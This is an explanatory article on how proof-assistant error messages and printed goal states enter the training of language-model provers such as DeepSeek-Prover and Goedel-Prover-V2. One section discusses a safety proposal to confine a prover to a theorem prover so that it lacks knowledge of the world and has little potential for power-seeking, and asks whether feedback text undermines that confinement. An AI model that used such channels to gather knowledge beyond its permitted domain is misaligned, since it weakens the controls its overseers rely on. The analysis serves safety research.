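# English error messages and printed goal states in the training of language-model provers

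## How a failed proof becomes text that a model reads

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks every step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to verify theorems, and engineers use them to prove that software behaves as specified. When part of a proof fails, the program returns an English error message with a position in the source, and it can also print what remains to be proved. Its developers wrote these messages for human users, but researchers now also pass them to provers, which are language models trained to write formal proofs. The prover takes the text as input and produces another attempt.

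A machine decides whether each of these proofs counts, but the English text around that decision makes it less certain that the training signal is purely formal. How much less certain depends on where the text comes from and when in training a model reads it.

Most Lean proofs are scripts of *tactics*. A tactic is a command that changes the statement still to be proved, splits it into several, or completes its proof. The *goal state* at any point in the script lists the available hypotheses and what is left to prove. According to the Lean manual, tactics build a proof term, which is a fully explicit version of the proof in Lean's underlying logic, and a small component called the *kernel* only checks proof terms.

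The text comes from the *elaborator*, which runs before the kernel and translates the notation that people type into the core logic, running tactics as it goes. It also logs errors and warnings, and stores the goal state at each point of the script in a side table for interactive use, as the Lean manual describes. A *pretty-printer* turns the stored terms back into readable notation. When a tactic fails, Lean logs the error before there is a complete proof for the kernel to check. The kernel's guarantee therefore covers accepted proofs but not messages. A bug in a tactic cannot establish a false theorem, but it can produce a confusing message, which then becomes training data for a model.

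Even the *verdict*, pass or fail, depends on more than the kernel. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) reject a candidate before Lean runs if it contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, or declares an axiom of its own. They also require the compiled theorem to match the one they asked for. Time limits matter too. When they rechecked 870 proofs that had timed out during training, allowing ten minutes each, 797 gave a result and 463 of those were valid. The verdict also depends on the *formal environment*, which is a version of the proof assistant with particular libraries and settings. When they ran 23,092 candidates under two versions of Lean, 259 verdicts changed.

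### A rewrite that fails on identical symbols

One failed proof from the same paper shows how much the printed text can leave out. The problem, mathd_algebra_440, belongs to miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems in formal notation. It supplies a real number x and a hypothesis h₀, which reads 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10, and asks for a proof that x = 5. The attempt has two steps:

```
have h₁ : 3 / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
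rw [h₁] at h₀
```

The first line states an auxiliary fact, h₁, and proves it with `norm_num`, a tactic that evaluates numerical expressions. The second line is meant to use h₁ to replace 3 / 2 / 3 in h₀ with 1 / 2. That would leave 1 / 2 = x / 10, which gives x = 5.

The first step succeeds. The second fails with a message that the rewrite tactic "did not find instance of the pattern in the target expression", along with the expression 3 / 2 / 3. Yet in the goal state printed a few lines earlier, h₀ begins with exactly those symbols.

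(The trace that Milikic and colleagues print is the output of a model they trained to predict Lean's responses. They confirm that Lean raises a rewrite error at this line, though its exact wording may differ.)

They don't explain the failure, but Lean's documented rules suggest a cause. Every number in Lean has a type, and the same digits can denote a natural number, an integer or a real. The right-hand side of h₀ contains the real number x, and both sides of an equation must have the same type, so the numerals on the left must also be real. Nothing in h₁ determines the type of its numerals, so they default to natural numbers, according to the Lean manual's section on numerals. The rewrite pattern is therefore a quotient of natural numbers, which doesn't match the quotient of reals in h₀.

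The error escapes notice at the first step because h₁ is true whether its numerals are natural numbers or reals. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, according to the Lean manual, so 3 / 2 is 1, then 1 / 3 is 0, and 1 / 2 on the other side is also 0. `norm_num` only has to prove 0 = 0. In the reals, both sides equal one half. Writing `(3 : ℝ)` for the first numeral of h₁ should set the type to ℝ and let the rewrite go through. All this is inferred from the manual, but it fits a mistake that Lean's users know well. On the community's chat forum, Jones (2024) could not see why Lean evaluated 2 × (−1/2) as −2, until he realised that it was dividing integers. Another user, David Loeffler, replied that the same default had caught him many times. In *why doesn't this fail?*, a beginner posting as rzeta0 (2024) was surprised instead that Lean accepted a proof that a natural number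 equals 4/3, which it did because 4/3 is 1 in the natural numbers.

The pretty-printer hides the difference because it prints numerals without their types, both in h₀, where they can only be real, and in the pattern. Isabelle, by contrast, leaves the type of an unconstrained numeral open and can print a type variable beside it. According to a mailing-list message by Kubota, Freek Wiedijk coined the term Pollack-consistency for a system's ability to correctly parse the formulas it has printed. The fragment 3 / 2 / 3 would fail a test of that sort, because it is a real number in h₀ but becomes a natural number when entered on its own. A prover that copies terms from a printed goal can make this mistake, and to repair it the prover needs to know Lean's default type for numerals, which the message does not include.

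By default, Lean's printer also replaces most proofs embedded in a term with a placeholder and starts cutting off nested terms at a depth of fifty, according to the Lean manual's chapter on proof states. Software between Lean and the model then edits the text again. Milikic and colleagues insert goal states as comments above the tactics they belong to, and errors as comments below the failing line. They drop warnings, omit hypotheses that have not changed since they were last printed, and stop at the first error. They do not mark hypotheses that have disappeared from the goal state, so the comments are not a full record of what is available at each point. A model that receives only these comments also cannot look up a term's type, as a person can by clicking on it.

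### How provers train on checked proofs

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer takes a base model pretrained on general text and code and trains it further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For a prover, the input is usually a theorem statement and the output a correct proof. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, commonly covers only the output, so the model practices writing proofs for given statements but not writing the statements.

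In *expert iteration*, a model produces its own training examples. The model samples many proofs, the proof assistant discards the failures, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining proofs before starting another round. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) applies this kind of loop to program verification in Verus, a tool for the Rust language, and adds a step that proposes new problems.

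*Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward* uses failures too. The model attempts a problem, a program turns the verdict into a number, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and training makes rewarded attempts more probable. Milikic and colleagues use a common variant called GRPO, with eight attempts per problem. In its standard form each attempt i receives the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

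where r holds the eight rewards. If two of the eight attempts pass, each pass gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the problem teaches nothing.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems for which the checker accepts at least one of k sampled attempts. Training can improve a prover's score at one k and not at another. After one pass through the training problems with rewards from Lean alone, the prover of Milikic and colleagues rose from 53.8% to 62.4% at pass@1 but fell from 72.8% to 71.3% at pass@32.

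In a *repair loop*, the model writes a proof, the proof assistant rejects it, and the model receives the failed proof, often with the error message, and writes another. Emily First, Markus Rabe and colleagues (2023) built an early version for Isabelle in *Baldur*. In their example, the model tries to prove a theorem about sums over a set and starts an induction without separating finite sets from infinite ones. Isabelle returns the error "Unable to figure out induct rule", with the command and line number, and this message is added to the next input along with the theorem and the failed proof.

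### Four places where the text can enter

Developers can include feedback text in a prover's *prompt at test time*. The model's weights stay fixed, and the message affects only the proof being repaired. Developers can do this with any language model, including one fine-tuned without error messages.

The text can also be part of *the input of supervised examples*, where it does affect the weights. First and colleagues had their model write one proof for every theorem in the training set, checked the proofs with Isabelle, and kept the failed ones with their error messages. Each failure became a new example, with the theorem, the wrong proof and the message as input and the original human proof as target. The loss is computed only on the target, so the model learns which proofs tend to follow which messages but does not learn to write messages.

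During reinforcement learning, the error message can appear in the model's input between two attempts at the same theorem, with a reward for the second. The reward may still depend only on whether that attempt passes. But the model is not trained to match a human proof here, so training strengthens any use of the message that raises the pass rate, even if a person would not read the message that way.

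The fourth place is *the reward*. An ordinary outcome reward discards the error message, so a proof with one mistyped numeral scores 0, just as a page of nonsense does. To save time, Milikic and colleagues base part of the reward on predicted feedback. While Lean checks a batch of proofs, a classifier and a second model, which is trained to reproduce Lean's goal states and error messages, judge the same batch on graphics processors. When the two models finish, Lean has checked about 43% of the proofs, and the models' predictions are used for nearly all the rest. Among these, a proof that passes the classifier is rewarded only if the second model completes its predicted feedback without producing an error message. Printed text can also affect a verdict from Lean itself. The labelling policy described above compares pretty-printed theorem statements, and Milikic and colleagues acknowledge that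 it can reject a proof only because a variable in the statement was renamed.

### Provers meant to know little of the outside world

The distinction between these routes is relevant to a proposal in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees. Their scheme needs a mathematical model of the system's environment, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier to certify that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Strong guarantees of this kind take a lot of specialised human labour, even for fairly simple properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to do much of that work, in a way that doesn't create a new danger.

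Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an agent that interacts only with a formal theorem prover and may only add to a library of formal facts. It would never encounter actions that meaningfully influence the real world, and it would not learn to communicate with people beyond formalising existing statements, reasoning about them and developing related theories. They conclude that the agent would lack "any significant knowledge of the outside world" beyond its restricted domains, and that this limits its potential for power-seeking.

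The claim excludes only some human language, since they say the agent would be exposed to mathematics and computer science in natural language. In the training method they outline, language models translate the informal literature into formal statements, and the prover can draw on proof sketches in ordinary prose. The prover then trains on its own successful proofs. Their passage on the agent does not discuss the proof assistant's error messages. English about types and induction rules would seem to fall within the computer science they allow, but a message with information about people or the physical world would not.

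Existing provers, by contrast, are built on models that acquire knowledge of the world in pretraining, before they receive any messages from Lean or Isabelle. First and colleagues fine-tuned Minerva, a model built on Google's general-purpose PaLM, and Milikic and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3. It is an open question whether feedback text adds to such models' knowledge or only prompts them to use it. For an agent confined in the way Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the same messages would be one of the few sources of such knowledge.

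## What Lean and Isabelle print, and who chose the words

What a prover confined in that way could learn from its messages depends on what they contain. Lean and Isabelle compute part of each message from the failed proof. Developers and library authors chose the rest, mostly for human readers, and a few of their choices reflect facts about people that no proof contains.

### From stored terms to a string

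According to Lean's API documentation, a message is a record with a file name, a position, a severity (information, warning or error) and the content. The content can combine fixed text, terms and whole goal states. Lean keeps the terms in its internal form, along with what the pretty-printer will need to turn them into text, including the local hypotheses and the printing options in force. Lean can also delay building part of a message until a program is about to display it, which avoids work on messages that are never displayed.

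In an editor, a user can hover over a term in this content to see its type, jump from a name to its definition, or unfold a long trace (a log of the steps Lean tried) one level at a time. For programs that need plain text, Lean *serialises* the message by running the printer and replacing the structured content with the resulting string, which loses the hover information. Where the editor would show a graphical component, the string contains whatever fallback text the component's author supplied.

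A language model may receive Lean's output as a string of text, but Lean's developers designed it for people to use interactively, according to Lean's manual, not as a system that takes in whole files and returns error messages. The *Interlude* on proofs in *Functional Programming in Lean*, an introductory book, presents proofs for convenience as if people wrote them in one go and then read the errors, which is how a prover that writes whole proofs has to work. But the book warns that the actual process is "much more pleasant", because Lean shows information about the proof as the cursor moves through it.

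### What the printer leaves out

More than forty options control the printer. By default, its output looks more like ordinary mathematics but omits information that Lean needed to check the term. The table lists the main omissions.

| What the default output omits | Example | Option that restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The type of a numeral | `3`, for a natural number or a real | `pp.numericTypes` |
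| Implicit arguments, which Lean infers | `xs.length`, without the type of the list's elements | `pp.explicit` |
| The target of a coercion, which converts a value to another type | `↑i` | `pp.coercions.types` |
| Proofs inside terms | `⟨0, ⋯⟩` | `pp.proofs` |
| The namespace in a name | `exp` for `Real.exp`, if the file has opened `Real` | `pp.fullNames` |

Turning on `pp.numericTypes` would have exposed the mismatch in the failed miniF2F rewrite. A broader option, `pp.all`, restores most of the missing information. In Lean's source code, it turns on implicit arguments, full names and embedded proofs, but it also turns off ordinary notation, so even `a + b` is printed as a function applied to a list of arguments. Users of the previous version, Lean 3, already disliked this tradeoff. Marasingha (2021), in *printing inferred quantities and `pp.all`*, asked for a way to see what Lean had inferred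 without losing the notation, and tried to build one from the individual options.

These options change the text a model receives but not what the kernel accepts, so two teams could train on the same proofs, checked by the same version of Lean, and give their models different text.

Printed goals contain labels as well as terms. The Lean Language Reference's *Reading Proof States* explains that when a tactic splits a goal, it usually names the new goals after constructors, parameters, structure fields or the kind of reasoning step. Induction on a natural number, for instance, produces goals called `zero` and `succ`. A dagger, as in `n✝`, marks a variable or hypothesis that the proof cannot refer to by name. The printed name lets a reader see where else the same object occurs, but a prover must assign a new name before it can refer to the object by name in its next attempt. A term such as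 `?m.47` stands for a value that Lean has not yet worked out. Lean generates the number automatically, and it may change between runs or versions, so it has no mathematical content for a model to learn.

### Five parts of a message

A message from Lean or Isabelle can contain a source position, an error category, printed formal terms, fixed English wording, and advice. Many messages lack some of these.

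The *source position* is the most mechanical part. In Isabelle's induction error it reads `At command "proof" (line 1)`. Developers still decide which piece of the source an error points to. Lean's `#eval` command evaluates an expression. If the expression contains a variable without a value, the error could go on the variable or on the command. The developer responsible put it on the variable because that seemed slightly friendlier.

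An *error category* consists of a severity and, for some errors, a name. For example, *Unknown identifier `exp` Error code* (Rats, 2025), a newcomer's request for help, includes a message with the error code `lean.unknownIdentifier`. Developers decide which failures share a name, and the failed proof then determines which name appears.

The type error that Lean's manual produces with `Nat.succ "two"`, which applies a function on natural numbers to text, is a good example of *printed formal terms*. The message contains the argument `"two"`, its type `String`, the required type `Nat`, and the whole application. The formal state determines all of these, given the printing options and the names in the library.

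People chose the names that appear in printed goal states. `Nat.succ` is short for "successor", and `zero_mul` is the theorem that 0 * m = 0. If someone consistently replaced every name in a library and its proofs with a random string, the kernel would still accept the proofs, and the printed terms would have the same structure. But a model could no longer use its knowledge of English or mathematical vocabulary to guess what an unfamiliar theorem is about.

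The same type error contains fixed English wording, such as "but is expected to have type", which a developer wrote once for every error of this kind. In Lean's message library, one function prints a term within the sentence if it has at most thirty characters, and otherwise puts it on its own line. Another joins a list with "and", and now includes the comma before "and" that it used to leave out. Traces mark each step with a tick, a cross or an explosion. A model may learn to rely on any of these regularities, although none depends on the proof. Developers can test that the wording stays the same with the command `#guard_msgs`, which compares a message with a stored copy and, by default, ignores only differences in line breaks and surrounding space.

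*Advice* suggests what the user might do about the failure, and Lean often labels it as a note or a hint. In an example from the Lean Language Reference, a user writes `.toNat` in a function that should turn Booleans into a number, and Lean looks for a function called `Nat.toNat`, which does not exist. Lean adds a note that it inferred this name from the expected type. A hint about an unused variable suggests removing it or starting its name with an underscore. According to Lean's release notes, other hints suggest valid names for arguments and cases or offer to insert the missing fields of a structure.

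Lean gives some advice only through the editor, not in the text of the error message. For an unknown identifier, the editor suggests similar names, including names from modules the user has not imported. A model that receives only the text "Unknown identifier `exp`" doesn't get these suggestions, so it has to recall or find the name of Mathlib's exponential function on the reals, `Real.exp`.

Lean produces such suggestions by searching the formal library, so the candidates are facts about the formal environment, but people decide which ones to show. For instance, `exact?` and `rw?` search for a theorem that proves or rewrites the current goal, and the user can then put the suggested tactic into the proof. Since version 4.22.0, both commands have left out declarations that belong to Lean's own machinery (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.22.0 (2025-08-14)*, 2025).

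### Named errors and a teaching game

Lean 4.22.0 also introduced named errors. The name appears in the editor and at the command line, and the message can link to an explanation in the manual. The Lean Language Reference's *Error Explanations* lists fourteen named errors, seven from 4.22.0, five from 4.23.0 and two from 4.26.0. They mostly concern definitions and types, such as an unreachable case or a type that Lean cannot infer, and there is no entry for a failed rewrite.

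Each explanation comes with examples of broken and corrected code. Lean's documentation requires the broken code to raise the error and the corrected code to compile, so a machine checks the examples but not the prose around them. The message includes the error's name and perhaps a link, but not the explanation itself, so a model without web access can connect the two only if it has processed that page elsewhere.

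The entry `inductionWithNoAlts`, from version 4.26.0, has its origin in a teaching game. The Natural Number Game introduces beginners to Lean by having them prove facts about arithmetic, and it uses its own version of the `induction` tactic. A player who wants to prove something by induction on m writes

```
induction m with n n_ih
```

and so names the new variable and the induction hypothesis in advance. Standard Lean expects a list of cases after `with`, and the names go inside the case for `succ`. Raza (2023), in *Noob Question about `induction` Tactic*, had played some of the game and then installed Lean, where a proof in the game's style failed. Two minutes later Kyle Miller replied that the game has its own tactics, and that Mathlib's `induction'`, with an apostrophe, accepts this form.

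Lean now has an error message for the mistake, explaining that a tactic or a case such as `| zero =>` should follow `with` and showing the identifier found there instead. The message is missing a word ("must followed by a tactic"), and any model trained on it will be trained on that error too. The explanation in the Lean Language Reference names the game and gives Miller's remedy.

Lean's grammar makes the game's form invalid, but the developers chose to give this mistake its own message and manual page, while many other invalid forms get a general syntax error. They presumably did so because so many learners arrive from the game, a fact about people that nobody could derive from Lean's logic. The message doesn't mention the game, so a model given only the message can learn that the mistake is worth explaining, but not why.

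### Isabelle's errors, proofs and counterexamples

Isabelle's error message "Unable to figure out induct rule" gives a position and a sentence, but no formal terms or advice. An induction rule is a theorem that reduces a claim about all objects of some kind to a few cases. Isabelle can often choose the rule itself, from the variable's type or from a fact the proof has just supplied. The failed proof from First and colleagues supplied no such fact about its set, but the human proof supplies the fact that the set is finite, which lets Isabelle choose the rule for finite sets.

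The message doesn't mention finiteness or any available rule. To use it, a model has to have learned what Isabelle checks when choosing a rule. The model could also name a rule itself, so that Isabelle doesn't have to choose. First and colleagues' model did this in another attempt, without having seen the message. It used `infinite_finite_induct`, which covers both finite and infinite sets, and finished the proof in two lines. A library author chose that name, which is more informative than the error to someone who reads English.

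People usually write Isabelle proofs in a declarative style, stating intermediate results and using English keywords such as `case`, `show`, `thus` and `hence`. First and colleagues relied on this style when they built their training data. They dropped the printed proof states, which made up most of the text in the original dataset, and argued that Isabelle proofs remain readable without them. They contrast this with Coq, another proof assistant, whose scripts are hard to follow without the states. Lean's tactic scripts are also hard to follow without them. Removing feedback text from an Isabelle prover's training would therefore still leave English words in every declarative proof, as well as the names of theorems.

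Isabelle's tools also print text when there is no error. Sledgehammer uses known facts to search for a proof of the current goal. If it finds one, it prints "Try this" followed by a replacement tactic for the user to insert, which Isabelle can check immediately. First and colleagues report that Sledgehammer cannot prove their example by default because the theorem requires induction.

Two other tools, Nitpick and Quickcheck, look for reasons to give up. They search for values that make a statement false and print them under a line announcing a counterexample. Lean's `grind`, a general-purpose automatic tactic released with version 4.22.0, can print values of this sort as well. The release notes ask it to derive a contradiction from six assumptions about numbers in an ordered ring:

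b ≥ 0, c > b, d > b, a ≠ b + c, a > b + c, a < b + d.

The tactic fails and returns a = 7/2, b = 1, c = 2, d = 3. These values satisfy all six assumptions, since b + c is 3 and b + d is 4, so the assumptions don't contradict each other. A reader can confirm this by arithmetic, without trusting the tactic. The useful part of such a message is formal, so feedback can be informative with hardly any English.

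### Who asks for better messages

Most requests for changes to error messages come from users who are stuck. Broshi complained that most errors were "very cryptic", and Jireh Loreaux replied by urging users to report bad messages loudly, since experts find it hard to remember what they did not know as beginners. Broshi did not have the programming skills to fix the messages himself. In December 2025 he started a discussion on the Lean community's forum, *Error messages suggestions* (Broshi, 2025).

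Broshi began with a notorious error message, "motive is not type correct". Suppose a goal contains `l[i]`, the item at position i in a list l, and the user wants to replace i with j. To form `l[i]`, Lean needs a proof that i is within the list's length, and this proof is part of the term although the printer hides it. Replacing i alone would leave a proof about i where Lean needs one about j. Lean's message is meant to explain what a motive is, but Broshi wanted it to highlight the parts of the goal that cause the error. He also wanted a clickable suggestion of other tactics that might work.

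Another of his examples came from a newcomer working on vector spaces, whose rewrite failed on the expression 0 • w + 0 • w. One zero belonged to a field K and the other was a natural number, but the printed expression again didn't show the difference. Broshi proposed that Lean print the types only in such places, as (0 : K) • w + (0 : ℕ) • w. Aaron Liu had a related problem with type errors in very large expressions. He could usually work out which part was at fault but not where it was in the expression.

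Everyone in this discussion was thinking of a person at a screen, and nobody mentioned language models. Coloured highlights and clickable suggestions would be of little use to a model that receives a string, but selectively printed types would remain in the text.

The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, was also writing error messages for people. In its roadmap for August 2025 to July 2026, it lists "clearer error messages" among its usability goals and promises diagnostics that help users understand what the automation is doing. The roadmap does not describe AI systems as readers of these messages.

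By March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, was arguing that developers should "Optimize Lean for AI too, not just humans", which he said nobody had done yet. His slides, *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026), describe a weekend in which ten agents running Anthropic's Claude built a small programming language in Lean and proved 52 theorems about it, while he wrote none of the code. He found the agents' reports on Lean's shortcomings more precise than those of human users.

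De Moura wanted failed tactics to return structured data as well as prose, and error messages to link to the documentation, because Claude reads the documentation. He also wanted a printer that shows implicit arguments without making terms unmanageably long, though he had little evidence that this would help. According to his slide, Claude "claims it will help", and he was checking with Anthropic. He proposed a next experiment in which one team of agents builds a difficult project and reports what gets in its way. Another team would change Lean in response, so models would influence the wording that later models read. People would direct both teams.

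Part of these proposals has since become official policy. According to Lean FRO's roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, AI-generated proofs increasingly use `grind` and `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about fixed-width binary numbers. The developers want both tactics, including their error messages and documentation, to serve AI agents as well as they serve people. They also plan to distribute `lean-beam`, a tool that AI agents use to interact with Lean, as part of Lean itself. The plan for messages covers only these two tactics, and provers trained before it learned from messages that developers had written for people.

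## Where the text enters the training of DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and others

Some of these provers trained on error messages, but the published training methods of others include no step in which the model reads one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published three Lean provers between May 2024 and April 2025. They were trained using proofs that Lean had accepted and pass-or-fail verdicts, and the second version added printed goal states. A group led from Princeton University released Goedel-Prover-V2 in the summer of 2025. It learned from error messages in both supervised examples and reinforcement learning.

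### DeepSeek's provers

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, collected 869,659 mathematics problems in English from websites and had a model based on DeepSeekMath-Base 7B translate them into Lean. They dropped statements that the model rated as poor or whose hypotheses contradicted each other, and kept 712,073. At least a fifth of these were still wrong, so the model looked for a proof of each statement and a proof of its negation at the same time, and stopped when Lean accepted either. The accepted proofs became training examples for the next round.

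Lean is only a filter in this loop, so its error messages have no influence on the model's weights.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) extracted the printed goal states from proofs that Lean had accepted and inserted them into the proofs as comments for training. They did this because a model that writes a whole proof in one go is not shown what each tactic leaves to prove, and one wrong guess can invalidate everything after it.

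V1.5's training loss covers the text of these comments, so the model learns both to write the goals Lean would print and to continue from them. In Baldur, the early Isabelle system by First and colleagues, the loss covered only the corrected proof. All the V1.5 proofs with inserted goals are valid, so the model learns nothing from them about the wording of error messages.

At test time, V1.5 does use errors, but only their position in the source. The model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it. A program then cuts the proof at the first error, keeps the tactics that worked, and adds Lean's current goal as a comment for the model to continue from. The model's input does not include the wording of the error message.

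One of the paper's examples is a competition problem, aime_1983_p9. It asks for a proof that (9x² sin² x + 4) / (x sin x) is at least 12 when x lies between 0 and π. The part of the proof already written shows that x sin x is positive and uses this to multiply both sides by it. Lean prints the new goal:

```
⊢ 12 * (x * x.sin) ≤ 9 * (x ^ 2 * x.sin ^ 2) + 4
```

In an English comment, the model first rearranges the goal to 9x² sin² x − 12x sin x + 4 ≥ 0 and notes that the left side is the square of 3x sin x − 2. It then finishes the proof with a single tactic and the fact that squares are never negative. The script contains only the command to rewrite, but the model can read the multiplied-out inequality from the printed goal instead of working it out. The goal contains no English prose, and the printer has shortened the script's `Real.sin x` to `x.sin`.

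The proof search can also return to earlier points and try something else, and goal states help to direct it. Different tactics can lead to the same goal state, so the program stores those tactics together as one node in a tree. Each attempt that adds at least one new node receives an internal reward, which steers the search toward goals it has not yet reached but does not change the model's weights. With the largest budgets, V1.5 proved 63.5% of miniF2F's test problems with the search and 61.1% with single-pass generation. The search did slightly worse without the printed goals.

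In reinforcement learning, Xin and colleagues sampled 32 proofs for each of about 4,500 theorems and gave each proof a reward of 1 or 0. They describe the model's input as a theorem statement in the main text, but as an incomplete proof with Lean's goal state in the caption of their overview figure. If the caption is accurate, printed goals were part of reinforcement learning too. Neither description includes error messages.

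V1.5 received far more English from another language model, DeepSeek-Coder V2, which wrote explanatory comments into the training proofs. The trained prover also writes such comments. A comment in one of its proofs mentions how long Anna, Bertram, Carli and David can hold their breath. The formal theorem is about four rational numbers, so this story would not have appeared in any goal or error that Lean printed for it.

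Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, also trained on accepted proofs and verdicts. For hard theorems, they had the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 reason in English and write an outline in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the proof of each intermediate claim. A smaller prover then worked on the claims separately. If it proved them all, the assembled proof and DeepSeek-V3's reasoning became a training example. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a 671-billion-parameter model on a few hundred such examples and on Lean proofs without reasoning.

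The reward was again 1 or 0 according to Lean's verdict, but early in reinforcement learning Ren and colleagues also penalised proofs that left out intermediate claims from the model's own plan. This penalty was based on the plan, not on anything Lean printed.

Their description of the fine-tuning data does not mention printed goals, but they say their expert iteration is largely the same as in V1.5, so some of the goal comments may have remained. None of the three training methods teaches the model to read an error message and respond to it.

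### How Goedel-Prover-V2 learns to correct proofs

First and colleagues had already trained Baldur on error messages in 2023, but without reinforcement learning. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, cite Baldur as a precedent and extend the idea to models that reason at length in English before they write a proof. Their training has five main steps:

1. Two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, attempt a large set of theorems. Their output becomes a first dataset of complete proofs.
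2. Lin and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on this dataset.
3. The fine-tuned models and the larger DeepSeek prover produce examples of self-correction. Lin and colleagues add these to the dataset and fine-tune again.
4. The improved models help to generate new problems of suitable difficulty, which lead to more training data and another round of fine-tuning.
5. Reinforcement learning follows, with half the inputs asking for a whole proof and half for a first correction.

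From the third step onwards, they also average each trained model's weights with those of the model it started from. This counteracts a loss of variety in the model's proofs that would lower its score when it has many attempts.

Qwen3's specific training on error messages begins with the self-correction examples, some of which the 671B DeepSeek prover produced on 144 Nvidia H100 processors. Ren and colleagues describe no training that taught the DeepSeek prover to read Lean's errors. If their account is complete, it had to rely on what its base model had learned from general text and code, or work out the mistake from the failed proof alone. Goedel-Prover-V2 then learned from its demonstrations, and could have picked up knowledge of English and Lean that the messages did not contain. Its ability to repair proofs would not reveal where that knowledge came from.

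Failed proofs also supply some of the new problems. The `extract_goal` tactic turns an unsolved goal into a separate theorem statement, and Lin and colleagues add these statements and their negations to the training set. Printed goals therefore enter training in a fifth way, as problems for the model to solve. An omission by the printer would do less harm here than in a repair. If it changed a numeral's type, the model would get a different theorem from the one intended, but Lean could still check any proof of it.

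For reinforcement learning, Lin and colleagues collected 50,000 difficult statements and 50,000 correction samples. Each correction sample contains a statement, a failed output from the fine-tuned model, and the associated error message. The model made eight attempts at each input, and Lean checked them all. Lin and colleagues used only inputs on which one to six attempts passed, so that each had both passing and failing attempts to compare and wasn't too easy. The 8B model trained on about 46,000 different inputs. For the 32B model, the paper gives 67,000 in one place and 64,000 in another.

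Their version of GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation in the formula given earlier, so apart from a penalty for overlong answers, the weight of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight corrections pass, each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. A correction that uses the message carefully gets the same weight as one that ignores it and starts the proof afresh, if Lean accepts both.

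Because the failed outputs were already in the dataset, the model trains on the mistakes of an earlier version of itself. This training does not reward a first attempt that fails in a way that is easy to repair. Reinforcement learning over the whole sequence of attempts could do so. Lin and colleagues explored this but decided against it, partly because of the engineering required and partly because they thought the method was still immature. Their reinforcement learning also covers only the first correction, although the prover makes up to two at test time.

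*ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on shortening Lean proofs, prints a slightly modified version of the repair prompt from Goedel-Prover's code. The prompt contains the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, with tags marking where in the proof the error occurred, followed by an instruction to analyze the message in detail before writing new code. If the training prompts included the same instruction, reinforcement learning strengthened whatever analyses tended to come before accepted proofs, whether or not the analyses were correct.

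The role of Lean's messages in training was not obvious when the Goedel-Prover-V2 models came out. In July 2025, Gavin Zhao asked on the Lean community's Zulip forum (*Discussion*, 2025) whether the feedback loop was meant for training or for use. Kaiyu Yang, a co-author of the paper, replied that it was "only in inference". He may have been thinking of the live exchange with Lean, since reinforcement learning used stored messages. The conference abstract of *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is clearer and lists training the prover to self-correct from Lean's feedback among the main contributions.

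### What self-correction adds, and what it costs

With self-correction, Lin and colleagues' 32B model rises from 88.1% to 90.4% at pass@32 on miniF2F's 244 test problems, and the 8B model from 84.6% to 86.7%. On PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from an American university competition, the 32B model solves 43 problems without self-correction and 57 with it. (The paper's introduction gives 44 for the lower figure.)

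However, when the prover can correct itself, each of the 32 "attempts" consists of a first proof and up to two corrections, as Shange Tang, another of the paper's authors, explained on the Lean Zulip thread. The prover can therefore submit up to 96 proofs for one problem. The length limit for each attempt also rises from 30,000 to 40,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. According to Bohan Lyu, also an author, this limit sometimes leaves no room for a second correction.

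Lin and colleagues report the prover's scores when it makes more attempts without corrections, which allows a rough comparison. The 32B model reaches 89.8% with 64 attempts and 90.5% with 128, so 96 independent proofs would probably do about as well as 32 attempts with corrections. The 8B model gains more from corrections, since its corrected score of 86.7% lies between its uncorrected scores for 128 attempts (86.5%) and 256 (87.0%).

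Self-correction looks better if the budget is counted in tokens. Both models score higher on 32 attempts with corrections, which have a combined limit of 1.28 million tokens, than on 64 attempts without them, which have a limit of 1.92 million. These are upper limits, and actual use may differ. The score differences are also small, given that one problem on miniF2F is worth 0.4 percentage points.

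The gain on PutnamBench is more impressive, at about a third more problems, but there are no results for a larger number of uncorrected attempts to compare it with. These gains do not by themselves show that the English in the messages helped, since a model might improve a failed proof without being told what was wrong with it. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues removed the error messages from the correction loop, and the prover did worse.

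Reinforcement learning seems to have helped corrections more than first attempts. During training, pass@32 levelled off for whole proofs but kept rising with self-correction. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because the earlier fine-tuning had too few good examples of correction.

They also tried goal-based repair. They used Lean's feedback to find the faulty part of a proof and `extract_goal` to turn what remained to be proved there into a separate problem. The model solved this problem, and the solution went back into the original proof. On miniF2F, this raised the score by one to two percentage points at a given budget, about the same gain as self-correction gave at pass@32, although the two comparisons measure the budget differently.

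### Other systems that use the messages

Like Goedel-Prover-V2, other provers of 2025 revised their proofs. Lin and colleagues describe Leanabell-Prover-V2, by Ji and colleagues, as another system with refinement loops based on the verifier's feedback. They also discuss Seed-Prover, which combines refinement with extensive search at test time and solved 331 PutnamBench problems, far more than Goedel-Prover-V2. But Seed-Prover is not open source and its computing budget is unclear, so one can infer little from its score about the value of feedback.

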